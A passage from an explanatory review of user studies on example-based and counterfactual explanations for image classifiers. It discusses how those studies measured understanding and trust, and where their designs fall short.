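| *Making Heads or Tails* | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| SCOUT, an older method | 77.4% | 62.8% |

For the last column, the researchers picked pairs on which their method matched body parts much better than the other methods did. The results suggest that matching parts help people learn, but this selection exaggerates the benefit a user would normally see. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much any of the methods helped.

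Both experiments test how well a network can teach people about birds. Suppose a network recognises one species by the water behind it. A faithful explanation would highlight the water, and a person who learned from it could predict the network well but might misidentify birds photographed elsewhere. The experiments would count this as a failure. To test people's understanding of the network, the researchers would have to ask people to predict its labels, particularly for pictures it gets wrong.

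According to Delaney and colleagues, Akula and colleagues came closer to doing this by measuring how often people agreed with a model's predictions. They reported that groups with counterfactual explanations did 30% to 40% better than those with none. But one of their experiments divided 20 experts among ten groups, so the result for the best method came from two people, who each saw five test pictures.

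### Feeling that one understands

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested a much larger group in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, but they measured opinions. On the website QuickDraw, 1,150 people drew common objects for a network to recognise. Some saw other drawings of the object they had tried to draw, such as an avocado, while others saw drawings of different objects, such as pears or potatoes.

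When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw examples of the intended object felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Examples from other classes did not reliably help. The researchers suggest that these examples sometimes surprised people by exposing the network's limitations. Delaney and colleagues add that the number of classes may have confused people, since one person could see examples from three.

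This is not evidence that same-label cases work better than different-label ones. When the network fails to recognise a drawing of an avocado, people put the drawing in the same class as the avocado examples, but the network does not. Someone can also feel that such examples make the failure clear and still be unable to predict the next one.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) generated versions of chest X-rays that the classifier labeled differently, for people without medical training. Mertes and colleagues' 2024 paper cites this work as evidence that such explanations can improve understanding and satisfaction more than methods that highlight important features. This supports using altered X-rays rather than highlighting, but it does not show that non-experts could predict the classifier's labels for new X-rays once the explanations were removed. Kelly and colleagues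 compared their own method with GANterfactual and one other generative method.

### When explanations persuade people of mistakes

An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. In van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, another 45 people practised with a program that gave wrong advice in six of 18 situations. They received feedback after each decision, so they could learn when not to trust the advice. In the test, they could still see both the advice and the explanations.

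People who saw either rules or examples followed the program's advice more often than people who saw no explanation, even when the advice was wrong. They did not make more correct decisions. Each example that matched the program's current advice described a past situation in which that advice was correct, which may have made the current advice seem safer than it was.

Pictures can have a similar effect. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 people judged a network's labels. Their trust fell once more than about 4% of the labels were wrong, but they considered the network's mistakes more correct when they saw explanations based on similar cases. A same-label case could mislead people in the same way. If the network calls a sneaker "ankle boot", a convincing picture of a boot beside it may make the label seem reasonable.

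A doctor often knows the label and needs to judge whether it is correct. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions on a five-point scale. They saw each prediction once with heat maps and once with an animation that gradually turned the X-ray into one with a different label. Because they were judging the prediction itself, an explanation could not raise their scores just by revealing the network's label. A useful explanation should raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones, whereas one that raises their confidence in both is only persuasive.
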